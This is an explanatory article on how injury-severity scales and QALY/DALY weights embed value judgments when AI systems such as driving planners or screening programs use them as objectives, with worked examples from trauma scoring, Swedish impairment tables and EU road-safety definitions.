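# Value judgments in the injury and health measures that AI systems optimise

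## What is a harm measure, and why would an AI system be given one?

A harm measure is a rule that turns injuries, illness or deaths into a number so that different kinds of outcomes can be compared. Hospitals, road agencies and health ministries have used such rules for decades. Trauma doctors grade individual injuries from minor to maximal on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Health economists count quality-adjusted and disability-adjusted life years (QALYs and DALYs), which combine length of life with health while alive. Transport departments assign a monetary value to each death that a safer junction is expected to prevent.

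Software needs a harm measure as soon as it chooses between actions that might hurt people. A driving program, for example, may score hundreds of possible paths and take the best one. If the paths carry different chances of different injuries, somebody has to supply a number for how bad each injury is, such as a broken leg compared with a death. A human driver who brakes for a cyclist never has to state that comparison.

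### Objectives and proxies

A system's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to make as large or as small as possible. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes one likely design for a self-driving car. The car's sensors have limited range and other objects block their view, so it works from probabilities about what is out there. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, where engineers decide what earns a reward and later rewards count for less than sooner ones.

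Roff was arguing against the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from five people onto one, which had come to dominate discussion of self-driving cars. A car makes a long series of choices with uncertain results, unlike the single choice with known results in the puzzle. Training also works only if someone has already specified what counts as right, so engineers can't derive it from the mathematics. Roff therefore locates the main moral decisions in the choice of objectives and in how engineers trade them off when they conflict. That seems correct, but engineers still have to compare harms, because a car that gives cyclists more room by driving closer to oncoming lorries shifts risk from one person to another.

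*Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (Li, Toumazis and Xiang, 2026) describes a program that decides each year, from age 50, whether a smoker or former smoker should have a CT scan. Its objective is to maximise total expected quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The program multiplies survival time by quality scores that vary with age, sex, smoking and the stage of any cancer. It subtracts an amount for the scan and a larger amount for a false alarm, and it gives less weight to distant years. It needs these numbers to determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each tumour found early.

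Li and colleagues wanted to protect the plan against errors in the estimated probabilities that a cancer appears and spreads. Their version plans for the worst case within a band around the best estimate. The quality scores, including the one for a false alarm, stay fixed at their standard values. In simulations, the cautious policies generally gained more QALYs on average, and in most settings they prevented lung cancer deaths but produced extra false positives. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on the fixed score for a false alarm.

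Designers can seldom measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care, and uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for cases where a proxy differs from what it is meant to represent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) recounts a well-known example, a healthcare algorithm that learned to predict costs as a proxy for need and systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because costs were the wrong target.

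Ricky Mouser, a bioethics fellow at Johns Hopkins, argues in *Valuation Pipelines in AI* on the Blog of the APA that when researchers optimise for a metric, they become willing to treat whatever it leaves out as only a means to what it counts. Mouser is writing about fairness metrics, but the same applies to harm measures. If the objective counts only deaths, the plan that scores best may allow any number of broken legs in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of one death.

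### Weights, exchange rates and the trouble with ranks

A weight is the number that a harm measure gives to one kind of harm, or one kind of person, relative to another. Weights imply exchange rates, which are how many harms of one kind the measure treats as equal to one harm of another. *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* gives an example in which sixty more years of life for a 20-year-old count as 60 DALYs, and sixty years of paraplegia, at a weight of 0.3, count as 18. The measure therefore treats three and a third cases of paraplegia as equal to one early death.

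The same example then adds prices. The health system will pay up to €80,000 per DALY to prevent the death, but €24,000, or 0.3 times as much, per DALY of paraplegia, because its limit rises with the severity of the condition. The life is now worth €4.8 million to the system and each case of paraplegia €432,000. It therefore takes just over eleven cases to match one death, more than three times as many as before, although the disability weight has not changed.

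Arithmetic like this requires a cardinal scale, one on which the distances between numbers are meaningful. Many injury scales are ordinal, which means they give only ranks, like the finishing places in a race without the times. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew this distinction in a form that statisticians still use. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the principle: a statistic is legitimate only if the conclusions drawn from it stay the same when we switch between equally good ways of numbering the same thing. Inches and centimetres are equally good for length. For ranks, any numbering that keeps the order is equally good, but switching between such numberings can change conclusions based on averages.

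One crash leaves two people with grade 3 injuries, and another leaves one person with a grade 1 injury and one with a grade 5. The average grade is 3 in both crashes. Relabelling grades 1 to 5 as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 changes neither the injuries nor their order, but the averages become 9 and 13, so the second crash looks worse.

A machine that plans under uncertainty cannot rely on injury ranks alone. Suppose one path carries a 10% chance of a grade 5 injury, while another makes a grade 2 injury certain. Knowing that grade 5 is worse than grade 2 does not settle which path is better. The planner has to multiply each injury's probability by an amount of harm, so its designers have to turn ranks into amounts.

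*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) shows designers openly choosing how to weight injuries. Its cost function for a path planner squares the factorial of an injury's rank. Ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 4, 36 and 576, so one injury at rank 4 counts as much as sixteen at rank 3. The stated aim is to amplify severe collisions so that the vehicle avoids them, which is sensible. Cubing the rank would also amplify them, but one rank 4 injury would then equal about 2.4 at rank 3, and no medical fact determines which ratio is right.

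### One number, two kinds of question

How likely an injury is to happen is a factual question that crash data can help answer. How bad the injury is compared with a death is a question of value, so more crash data will not settle it. The usual definition of risk puts both into a single figure. The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Engineers multiply the two. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a research design for choosing a car's path, describes the probability as "mainly a technical task" and says that the estimate of harm raises ethical questions.

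The harm term contains facts as well as value judgments. Faster impacts injure people more, whatever anyone's ethics. The value judgment is in comparing how bad different injuries are. Once probability and harm have been multiplied, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A risk of 0.001 might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death, with death set at 1, or a one-in-a-hundred chance of an injury that somebody decided was a tenth as bad.

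The philosopher Andrew Schroeder finds the same mixture in public health statistics. An early edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, which tallies health losses by cause, attributed 28 million lost years of life to malaria. The study had weighted those years by the victim's age, most heavily at 25. Schroeder writes in *Value choices in summary measures of population health* that the figure therefore combined "an empirical fact" and "an ethical claim".

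Readers cannot always tell from a number alone whether it reflects a value judgment. Schroeder imagines economists who all discount the future benefits of a vaccine by 3% a year. One does so because a good study found a 3% yearly chance that a cheap cure will make the vaccine unnecessary. Another does so because of a belief that people owe more to their contemporaries than to later generations. Only the second has made a value judgment, although their spreadsheets are identical.

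Schroeder also separates the values in a measure from the values in its use. Someone can measure flats in square feet without believing that a square foot of closet is worth as much as one of kitchen, but someone who rents whichever flat is largest is acting as if it is. The distinction matters for software because a person reading a DALY total in a report can still weigh other things, while a program with that total as its sole objective cannot. Used this way, even a purely descriptive measure becomes a complete statement of what matters.

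People disagree about whether to put numbers on harm. The health economist Alan Williams, whom Schroeder quotes, held that ethical slogans stay vague until someone quantifies them, and that only then can anyone apply a rule consistently and check how it performs. Mouser worries that the choice of metric settles moral trade-offs in advance, and that this choice often depends on what other researchers happened to use. They can both be right, but Williams's view is stronger when the people who choose the metric know they are making a moral choice and say so.

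### Three legs or ten years

An invented example shows how much can depend on one weight. A safety budget or program can do one of two things. Option A prevents the death of an 80-year-old who would have lived 10 more years. Option B prevents three leg impairments at age 30, each of which would have lasted 50 years.

Counting deaths favours A, which prevents one death while B prevents none. Counting healthy years lost gives A a score of 10, if those ten years would have been healthy. B scores 3 × 50 = 150 years multiplied by the disability weight, a number from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The two options tie at a weight of 10/150, or about 0.067. The count favours A if the weight is lower than that and B if it is higher.

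Real weights for leg injuries fall on both sides. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) uses reports from 29,770 injured people in five countries about their mobility, pain, mood and daily activities. It compares the resulting weights with those in the 2013 Global Burden of Disease study (GBD 2013), most of which came from panels who judged short written descriptions. The table applies some of these weights to the invented case. The weights based on patients' reports are for people admitted to hospital, a year after the injury.

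| Injury and source of the weight | Weight | B's score (A scores 10) | Count favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one leg, with treatment, GBD 2013 | 0.039 | 5.9 | A |
| Broken thigh bone, GBD 2013 | 0.042 | 6.3 | A |
| Broken kneecap, lower leg or ankle, GBD 2013 | 0.055 | 8.3 | A |
| Broken kneecap, lower leg or ankle, patients' reports | 0.142 | 21.3 | B |
| Broken thigh bone, patients' reports | 0.243 | 36.5 | B |

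Many readers will object to the top row, where three people who live from 30 to 80 without a leg lose less in total than one person who dies at 80. Part of the gap between the two sets of weights is factual. People admitted to hospital tend to have worse fractures, and Gabbe and colleagues found a weight of just 0.015 for people in the lower-leg group who only visited an emergency department. Another part concerns whether the panel's or the patient's judgment should count. The uncertainty within a single source can also matter. The GBD 2013 range for the lower-leg group runs from 0.036 to 0.081, and the tipping point falls within it.

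Other inputs change the result just as easily. Discounting future years at 3% raises the tipping point to about 0.11, because B's benefits come later. If instead A has only a 50% chance of working, its score drops to 5, the tipping point halves, and every row in the table favours B. Doubling all the weights would have had the same effect, so one can't tell from the result whether it changed because of a discovery about the world or a change of moral opinion.

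Esposito and Hassoun give a harsher example, in which only one of two 60-year-olds can be treated. One has a disability weighted at 0.6 and is about to die of a heart attack. The other is healthy but about to have a stroke that will leave a disability weighted at 0.7. Saving the first person's life averts 8 DALYs and preventing the second person's disability averts 14, so minimising DALYs would mean treating the healthy person and letting the disabled person die. Esposito and Hassoun compare this result to "Sparta's cliff".

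### Objective, test or statistic

A harm measure can be an objective that an AI system minimises as it acts, a test that the system must pass before release, or a statistic that someone reports afterwards.

For self-driving cars, the most familiar kind of harm measure is the reported statistic. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers on similar streets. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a "serious injury or worse", or about 3 where the benchmark predicts 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%. The reported reduction therefore depends on the harm measure, and each measure sets how much one kind of harm counts relative to another. The serious category counts a fatal crash the same as one that causes an incapacitating injury, and it leaves out crashes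 with only lesser injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that outsiders can make such comparisons only for operators that publish their mileage.

Waymo treats these figures as a check after the fact and bases its judgment of readiness on a separate safety case. Similar tests are now entering international rules. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), makers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring it on the road. The word "unreasonable" leaves open how to weigh injuries against deaths, so a fleet that killed fewer people than human drivers do but broke more legs could pass or fail depending on the weights the assessor chose.

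Explicit harm objectives in cars are still mostly research. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) is about computing risk fast enough for a planner to minimise it, or keep it under a limit, in real time. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) calculates the expected severity of a collision from the different parties' perspectives. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a driving system that multiplies collision probability by estimated harm, separately for the car and for the other road user. Medicine has gone further, since the UK already ranks most adults waiting for a liver by predicted survival gained. A measure used to judge a system can also become an objective in its design. A company that regulators and newspapers judge by serious-injury crashes has every reason to tune its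 software to reduce that figure, whether or not the figure appears in the code.

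## What do injury-severity scales measure, and what do they miss?

Most injury-severity scores start from the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury separately as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximal, usually fatal). Researchers first drew it up in the mid-1960s to track injuries in car and aircraft crashes, according to *Evolution of the Abbreviated Injury Scale* (2018), and hospitals now use it for many kinds of injury. The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM), a non-profit organisation that owns the codebook, describes the scale as "consensus derived" in its position statement *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*.

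A coder reads the medical notes, finds the injury in the AIS dictionary and copies down the grade that a group of experts has already given it. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* (Rau, Wu and colleagues, 2017) explains that experts chose the grades for the dictionary's 1,322 injuries because calculating them from outcomes was not feasible. Threat to life counts most, but Rau and colleagues also list the energy of the impact, organ damage, permanent impairment and length of treatment among the things a grade reflects. The editors of the 2005 edition wrote that "the precise dimensions of severity have not been explicitly determined", so nobody can say exactly how much each factor counts.

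A person's maximum AIS, or MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury. Someone with a single grade 3 injury has a MAIS of 3, and so does someone with grade 3 injuries to the chest, arm and leg. The usual cut-off for a serious injury is MAIS3+, meaning a MAIS of 3 or above. US agencies price injuries by MAIS grade, as fractions of the value they assign to a death, and a driving algorithm also uses MAIS3+.

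### Squaring a rank

Susan Baker and colleagues introduced the Injury Severity Score (ISS) in 1974 for patients with several injuries. A coder sorts the injuries into six body regions (head or neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs and pelvis, and skin) and takes the highest AIS grade in each of the three worst-hit regions. The score is the sum of the squares of those three grades. A patient with a grade 4 chest injury, a grade 3 leg injury and a grade 2 face injury scores 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. The maximum is 75, given for grade 5 injuries in three regions or for any grade 6 injury.

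Baker's team squared the injury grades before adding them because patients with injuries at grades 4 and 3 did not die at the same rate as patients with grades 5 and 2, although both pairs add up to 7. They chose the sum of squares as "the simplest nonlinear function", and it tracked deaths in their sample well. Dehouche (2022), in *The injury severity score*, went back to their original data on 2,128 people taken to eight Baltimore hospitals after vehicle crashes in 1968 and 1969.

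But squaring the grades also fixes how injuries of different severity compare. Because 25 = 16 + 9, the ISS treats one critical injury as equal to a severe injury plus a serious one. Yet Rau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with a single grade 5 injury died more often than people with a grade 4 and a grade 3 injury, a difference of 32%. Cubing the grades would have given 125 against 91. A newer score triples with each grade, which makes the critical injury worth 27 and the other two worth 9 and 3. As with the path planner's squared factorial, the grades alone give no reason to prefer one of these rules.

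In the original Baltimore figures, patients with the same Injury Severity Score had different death rates. Among patients who scored 34, 43% of those with injuries graded 4, 3 and 3 died, compared with 59% of those with injuries graded 5 and 3. Mortality was also lower at a score of 45 (grades 5, 4 and 2) than at a score of 43 (grades 5, 3 and 3), at 62% compared with 86%.

Dehouche also shows that identical improvements can reverse the ranking of two patients. One has two grade 4 injuries and scores 32. The other has injuries of grades 5, 2 and 2 and scores 33, which ranks as worse. If each patient's worst injury improves by one grade, the scores become 25 and 24, and the first patient now ranks as worse.

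The ISS is still useful for ranking patients. Squaring and cubing the injury scores give different rankings in only 84 of the 1,485 possible pairs of injury profiles, and Dehouche concludes that the ISS is a generally robust rule for deciding whom to treat first. That decision requires only the order of severity, but planning under uncertainty also requires knowing how much worse one profile is than another, which nobody has measured.

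### The same grade in different parts of the body

Adding grades across body regions assumes that a grade 4 leg injury is about as dangerous as a grade 4 head injury. Rau and colleagues tested this assumption using records of adults admitted to a trauma centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, between 2009 and 2016. They compared patients who had injuries of the same grade in different regions, adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and overall severity.

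At grade 3, the odds of dying were 0.3 times as high for patients with limb injuries as for patients with head or neck injuries. At grade 4, they were 8.4 times as high. At grade 5, the odds for patients with abdominal injuries were a tenth of those for patients with head or neck injuries. Some of these groups were small, the range for the 8.4 figure is about 3 to 25, and the study left out people who died before reaching the hospital. Even so, limb injuries had lower odds of death than head or neck injuries at grade 3 and higher odds at grade 4, so multiplying all limb grades by one correction factor would not fix the scale. Fixing it would require a separate risk for each combination of body region and grade.

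This is a factual flaw that enough patient records could fix. Replacing every grade with an observed death rate would give a much better measure of who dies, but it would still leave out what happens to the survivors.

### What happens to the survivors

Swedish researchers have built a table that gives the risk of permanent medical impairment, instead of death, for each body region and injury grade. Permanent medical impairment means lasting pain, loss of function or mental dysfunction, and is rated as a percentage. *Differences in Long-Term Medical Consequences Depending on Impact Direction Involving Passenger Cars* (Stigson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2015) describes how the rating works. Doctors read the patient's records from before and after the crash and apply grading rules that all Swedish insurers share. They usually settle the figure after about three years, once further improvement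 is unlikely. A public commission also examines any case rated above 10%.

The scale runs from 1% to 99%. Losing the end of a thumb rates 8%, whiplash up to 18%, damage to a limb joint 1% to 40%, and a spinal cord injury 20% to 97%. Doctors ignore the person's job and hobbies, so a pianist and a bus driver get the same 8% for the same thumb injury. Ignoring these differences is itself a value judgment, which treats people equally but disregards how much the loss matters to each of them.

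To build the risk tables, researchers followed 20,484 car occupants for at least five years after crashes between 1995 and 2001. For each body region and AIS grade, they calculated how often an injury left an impairment of at least 1% and of at least 10%. The table shows a selection of these rates.

| Body region | AIS 1: risk of 1%+ | AIS 3: risk of 1%+ | AIS 1: risk of 10%+ | AIS 3: risk of 10%+ |
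|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck spine | 16.7% | 80% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Leg | 17.6% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Head | 8.0% | 50% | 2.5% | 35% |
| Chest | 2.6% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Abdomen | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

"Minor" injuries to the cervical spine, which include whiplash, are about four times as likely to leave a lasting impairment as "serious" chest injuries. The chest injuries are more likely to kill, but most people who survive them recover.

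For a person with several injuries, the researchers combine the risks. If the separate risks are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of at least one lasting impairment is

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

A person with AIS 1 injuries to the cervical spine and a leg has a 0.833 chance of escaping impairment from the neck injury and a 0.824 chance of escaping it from the leg injury. Multiplying these gives 0.686, so the risk of impairment is about 31%. The person's ISS is 2 out of 75 and their MAIS is 1, so a count of MAIS3+ casualties excludes them. The same count includes someone with a single AIS 3 chest injury as one serious casualty, although their risk of impairment is 4%.

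The risk depends heavily on the threshold. If only impairments of 10% or more count, the first person's risk drops from 31% to 2.5%, because the leg injury adds nothing. Sweden defines a serious injury as one that leaves an impairment of at least 1%, well below the impairment from losing the tip of a thumb. Many people would not call a 1% impairment serious, and a government could defend a 10% threshold equally well.

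The formula also assumes that injuries are independent. If some people recover badly from everything, it overstates the chance of at least one impairment. At the 10% threshold it can also understate impairment, because it does not count two 6% impairments in the same person. Extra injuries do seem to matter, though MAIS counts only one injury and the ISS at most three. Gabbe, Simpson and colleagues (2014), in *Association between the Number of Injuries Sustained and 12-Month Disability Outcomes*, studied 27,840 adults hospitalised with injuries in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The risk of a poor recovery a year later rose by 8% with each additional type of injury. Recovery was poor for 53% of patients with one type and 85% of those with eight or more.

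Stigson and colleagues examined 61,440 injuries to 36,743 car occupants insured by the Swedish company Folksam. Nearly 12% of the occupants were left with an impairment of 1% or more. Injuries rated AIS 1, the lowest severity on the scale, accounted for 80% of the impairing injuries at that level and 70% at the 10% level. Whiplash alone accounted for 64% at the 1% level. A single AIS 1 injury seldom does lasting damage, but these injuries are so common that they make up most of those that do.

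Doctors rate the impairments in these insurance claims, which matters because money is at stake and whiplash in particular invites suspicion. Stigson, Bostrom and Kullgren, in *Health status and quality of life among road users*, followed up people with permanent impairments years after their crashes and found that higher ratings went with greater loss of health. As early as 1986, Gustafsson, Nygren and Tingvall wrote in *Permanent Medical Impairment Among Road-Traffic Victims and Risk of Serious Consequences* that neither AIS nor the ISS described long-term risks very well.

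### Cyclists or car occupants?

A road agency with a limited budget has to decide whose injuries to prevent first, and its decision can depend on the severity scale it uses. In 2014 Swedish hospitals reported injuries to 10,736 cyclists and 3,996 car occupants. Analysts estimated the impairment figures below by adding up each injured person's risk of impairment.

| Measure, Sweden 2014 | Cyclists | Car occupants | Cyclists per car occupant |
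|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 10,736 | 3,996 | 2.7 |
| MAIS2+ | 4,148 | 673 | 6.2 |
| MAIS3+ | 397 | 179 | 2.2 |
| Impairment of 1% or more | 2,145 | 1,664 | 1.3 |
| Impairment of 10% or more | 257 | 273 | 0.9 |

More than twice as many cyclists as car occupants had MAIS3+ injuries, but among the same patients in the same year, slightly more car occupants had an impairment of 10% or more. This is probably because the two groups suffer different kinds of injury. Cyclists often break arms and wrists, which score 2 or 3 but mostly heal well enough to leave less than 10% impairment. Car occupants strain their necks, an injury that scores only 1 but is sometimes permanent.

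The gap at the 10% level is too small to support a conclusion. The risk tables come from car occupants, and cyclists may not recover from a broken leg at the same rate as drivers. But it would take a large error in the tables to remove the fall from a ratio of 2.2 to one of 0.9.

Measured harm also depends on who counts as a road casualty. Swedish hospitals also treated 11,641 pedestrians who had fallen in the street with no vehicle involved, and official crash statistics leave them out. Their falls led to an estimated 2,645 impairments of 1% or more, more than for cyclists or car occupants. Efforts to reduce lasting harm on the roads should probably address hazards such as ice and kerbs.

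These choices affect how money is spent. Four in five of the cyclists' impairments came from crashes with no other vehicle, which better car brakes and median barriers don't prevent. Under the road-safety plans of the time, analysts expected impairments to fall by 28% among car occupants and 4% among cyclists between 2014 and 2030.

### The EU's definition of a serious injury

Until 2013, EU countries had no common definition of a serious injury. The European Commission's *Serious Injuries* (2018) lists the national definitions: more than 24 days of impaired health in Austria, at least 24 hours in hospital in Germany, hospital care or more than eight days to heal in Hungary, and no definition in Italy. Police officers usually decided at the roadside whether an injury was serious. In January 2013 the Commission and the national governments' road-safety group adopted MAIS3+ as the common definition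 and asked countries to report figures on that basis from 2014.

Tingvall, Ifver and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of adopting a MAIS 3 injury target for road safety*, used Swedish hospital reports from 2007 to 2012 to test the effects of the new definition. The problem looked substantially different depending on whether they counted deaths, MAIS3+ injuries, MAIS2+ injuries or permanent impairment. Counting deaths highlighted people in vehicles on fast roads, while using lower thresholds of injury or impairment highlighted cyclists and pedestrians in towns. They welcomed a common definition but wanted particular attention given to the AIS 1 diagnoses that often have lasting effects.

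The Commission describes injuries at grade 3 and above as the ones that involve "significant or long-term damage", but it acknowledges that some experts doubt whether MAIS3+ is the best measure of long-term impairment. Their reasons are that a neck injury can look minor at first and get worse, and that a lower-leg injury that is not life-threatening may take longer to heal.

A yes-or-no cut-off also loses information about severity. MAIS3+ counts a grade 3 injury and a grade 5 injury as one casualty each, and leaves out grade 2 injuries. FERSI's *Uniform approach to classification of injuries* (2014), a paper from a group of European road-safety institutes, questioned the cut-off for this reason and asked for a debate on reporting every level. FERSI also warned of "comparing apples and oranges", because countries using the shared definition could still produce their numbers differently, by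 adjusting police figures, using hospital records or linking the two.

### Grading function instead

The Injury Impairment Scale gives each injury in the AIS dictionary a second grade, from 0 to 6, for the impairment it is likely to cause a year later. Thirty-five experts set these grades by consensus, considering movement, thinking, appearance, the senses, sexual function and pain (Lapostolle, Gadegbeku and colleagues, 2009, *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement*).

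Lapostolle and colleagues used the expert scale to sort casualties around Lyon into short-term and lifelong cases. A broken thigh bone with an impairment grade of 0 was counted as short-term, with a standard duration of about 53 days. With a grade of 1, it was counted as a lifelong disability. The sorting also affected the overall results. Spinal cord injuries made up 0.4% of the injuries between 2002 and 2006 but almost a third of the years casualties lived with disability.

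The Functional Capacity Index scores a person's level of function over the 12 months after an injury, from 0 to 100, where 100 means no limitations. It combines ten physical functions, so someone who can walk and lift without difficulty but is now too afraid to get into a car would presumably score high.

Both measures are meant to capture the right thing, but the Injury Impairment Scale has the same weakness as AIS because experts set its ranks by consensus. The Swedish tables have the advantage that researchers based them on what later happened to injured people.

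### The case for keeping AIS

The main drawback of measuring impairment directly is the wait. An agency that rebuilds a junction this year wants to know next year whether it worked, but each casualty's final rating takes three years. A coder can, however, assign AIS grades as soon as doctors have made a diagnosis. AAAM adds that the scale uses standard medical terms and that crash investigators and hospitals around the world already know it.

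*Injury coding in a national trauma registry*, an audit at one major trauma centre, found that poor coding of individual injuries did not shift the median Injury Severity Score (ISS) for the whole group of patients. Comparing hospitals by ISS therefore looks reasonably safe, although coding errors can still distort a particular patient's predicted risk of death. Comparing decades is harder because the injury grades used to calculate the score have changed between editions.

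Injury severity also partly predicts recovery. Hung, Kifley and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of injury severity on long-term outcomes following motor vehicle crashes*, followed 2,019 people in New South Wales for a year. People with severe injuries recovered less well, whether severity was defined as a week or more in hospital or as an ISS of 12 or more. The long-stay group scored about 9 points lower on a standard measure of physical health and 3 points lower on mental health. The study excluded the most trivial and most catastrophic injuries, so its findings describe the middle of the range.

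The strongest argument for AIS may be that the Swedish impairment tables are based on it. The tables list the risk of impairment for each body region and AIS grade. MAIS3+ is derived from the same codes but ignores the body region, the number of injuries and everything below grade 3. A country that records full AIS codes can publish both figures from the same data with little extra work. Most of the objections in this section apply to the summaries rather than to the coding system.

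### Disability after minor crashes

Recent studies suggest that severity scores miss much of the disability that follows crashes. Redelmeier, Bhatt and Drover (2026), in *Prior Concussions and Risk of Disability for Patients*, tracked 907,984 adults who went to emergency departments in Ontario after a crash. Their average ISS was about 2.4, and hospitals admitted only 4% of them. Even so, 54,678 later applied for long-term disability support, a rate of 5.7 per 1,000 a year, compared with about 3 per 1,000 in the general population. Hospitals had admitted fewer than 38,000 of the patients, so more than 16,600 of the applicants had gone home from the emergency department.

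The crash did not cause all of that disability. Each extra ISS point raised the risk by about 2%, so ten extra points raised it by roughly 22%. A previous diagnosis of anxiety doubled the risk, and living in one of the poorest neighbourhoods nearly doubled it. People who are already struggling may crash more often, and an application for support doesn't show what caused the disability. The Ontario figures are good evidence that people with low scores can still have poor outcomes, but much weaker evidence of how many disabilities a safer car would have prevented.

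Kjeldgård, Stigson and colleagues (2024), in *Sickness absence and disability pension after road traffic accidents*, dealt with part of this problem by matching 20,177 injured Swedish workers with 100,885 similar people who had not been in a crash. In the first year, car occupants took the least extra sick leave for their injuries of any road-user group. In the second year, their overall extra sick leave was the highest, at 15 days. Disability pensions among car occupants and pedestrians rose further above the matched group's level every year for four years, while cyclists had no excess.

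This finding fits the impairment tables better than it fits MAIS3+, where cyclists were the larger group. It should be discounted somewhat, because in the year before the crash the injured car occupants already took eight more days of sick leave than their matches, and twice as many of them received specialist mental health care. Most of the excess after the crash was also recorded under diagnoses other than injury. Some of those diagnoses, such as chronic back pain or depression, could be consequences of the crash, but the registers cannot show how many.

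## How are QALYs and DALYs calculated, and where do their weights come from?

QALYs count healthy years gained, and DALYs count healthy years lost.

To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the years a person spends in each state of health by a quality score, then adds the results:

QALYs = (years in state 1 × quality of state 1) + (years in state 2 × quality of state 2) + …

Suppose a patient with heart disease would live 10 years at a quality of 0.6 without an operation, and 12 years at 0.75 with one. The totals are 6 and 9 QALYs, so the operation gains 3. Half of that gain comes from better health during the first ten years (10 × 0.15) and half from the two extra years (2 × 0.75), although the total doesn't show the split.

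DALYs also have two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person could still have expected to live. Years lived with disability are the number of new cases multiplied by the disability weight and the average duration. Suppose crashes in one town kill two people who could each have expected to live 40 more years, and leave ten others with spinal cord injuries below the neck that last 30 years. The deaths account for 2 × 40 = 80 years of life lost. GBD 2013 gives treated injuries of this kind a weight of 0.296, so the injuries account for 10 × 0.296 × 30 = 88.8 years lived with disability. Adding the two gives 168.8 DALYs.

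These formulas still leave choices open. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways of deciding how long someone who died would otherwise have lived. The GBD uses one ideal life expectancy for every country, while Scotland and Estonia use their own national figures. An older method counts only the years lost before a fixed age such as 75, so a death at 76 adds no lost years. The GBD also used to weight years by age and discount future ones, but it dropped both in its 2010 edition.

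The DALY total for a given year also depends on when the years of disability are counted. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* (Polinder, Haagsma and colleagues, 2012) found that 25 of 31 studies started from new cases, as the town example does. GBD 2010 instead counted the disability of everyone living with a condition, one year at a time. By that method, the ten spinal injuries add about 3 DALYs in the first year and the rest in later years, while the two deaths still add 80 at once. Anyone who judged a new junction on a single year's total would therefore be judging it mostly on deaths.

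Some people have several conditions, and simply adding the weights can give a total above 1. Severe multiple sclerosis (0.719) and severe depression (0.658) add up to 1.377, which would make a year with both worse than a year lost to death. Most studies avoid this by multiplying what is left of full health:

combined weight = 1 − (1 − 0.719)(1 − 0.658) = 0.904

### What people have to give up

Most methods for finding a weight ask people what they would sacrifice for better health. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in a given state of health and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If the two options seem equally good when the treatment has a 90% chance of success, the state scores 0.9. The score also depends on the respondent's attitude to risk. If two people dislike deafness equally, the one more averse to risk will demand better odds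 and so give deafness a higher score.

A time trade-off replaces the risk with a shorter life. Someone who thinks 8 years in full health are as good as 10 years with a condition gives it a score of 0.8. The answer depends on how people feel about their later years. A parent who wants to see a child grow up may refuse to give up any time, and the condition then scores 1, as if it did no harm.

In the person trade-off, respondents say how many cases of a condition in other people would be as important to prevent as one death. An answer of four for paraplegia gives it a disability weight of 0.25. Respondents have to decide what is fair between strangers, and someone who believes that no number of lesser harms can outweigh a death will push every weight towards 0.

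On a visual analogue scale, respondents mark each condition on a line from 0, the worst health they can imagine, to 100, the best. The task is easy, but Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, point out that the marks don't show what trade-offs people would accept. Respondents also tend to rate conditions as more severe on this scale than in the trade-off methods.

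Researchers also have to choose whom to ask. For QALYs, patients often describe their own condition on a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then convert the answers into a score using a table of values built from interviews with the general public. For DALYs, the 1996 GBD relied on ten health experts. Of the 22 sets of disability weights that Haagsma and colleagues reviewed, 17 came from panels or surveys, and ten of those used medical experts.

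Experts know about many conditions but may have lived with none of them. Patients know their own condition very well, but they often adapt to it and may then rate it as mild. Researchers who prefer weights from the general public argue that in a democracy the public's views should guide public spending. That is a good reason to ask citizens how to share out a budget, but a weaker reason to rely on their guesses about what blindness is like.

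### Which of these two people is healthier?

For GBD 2010, researchers replaced the ten experts with 30,230 members of the public. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and a web survey open to anyone. For each question, respondents were given descriptions of two imaginary people in a few plain words, usually without the name of the disease, and chose which was healthier. Even people who had never been to school could answer.

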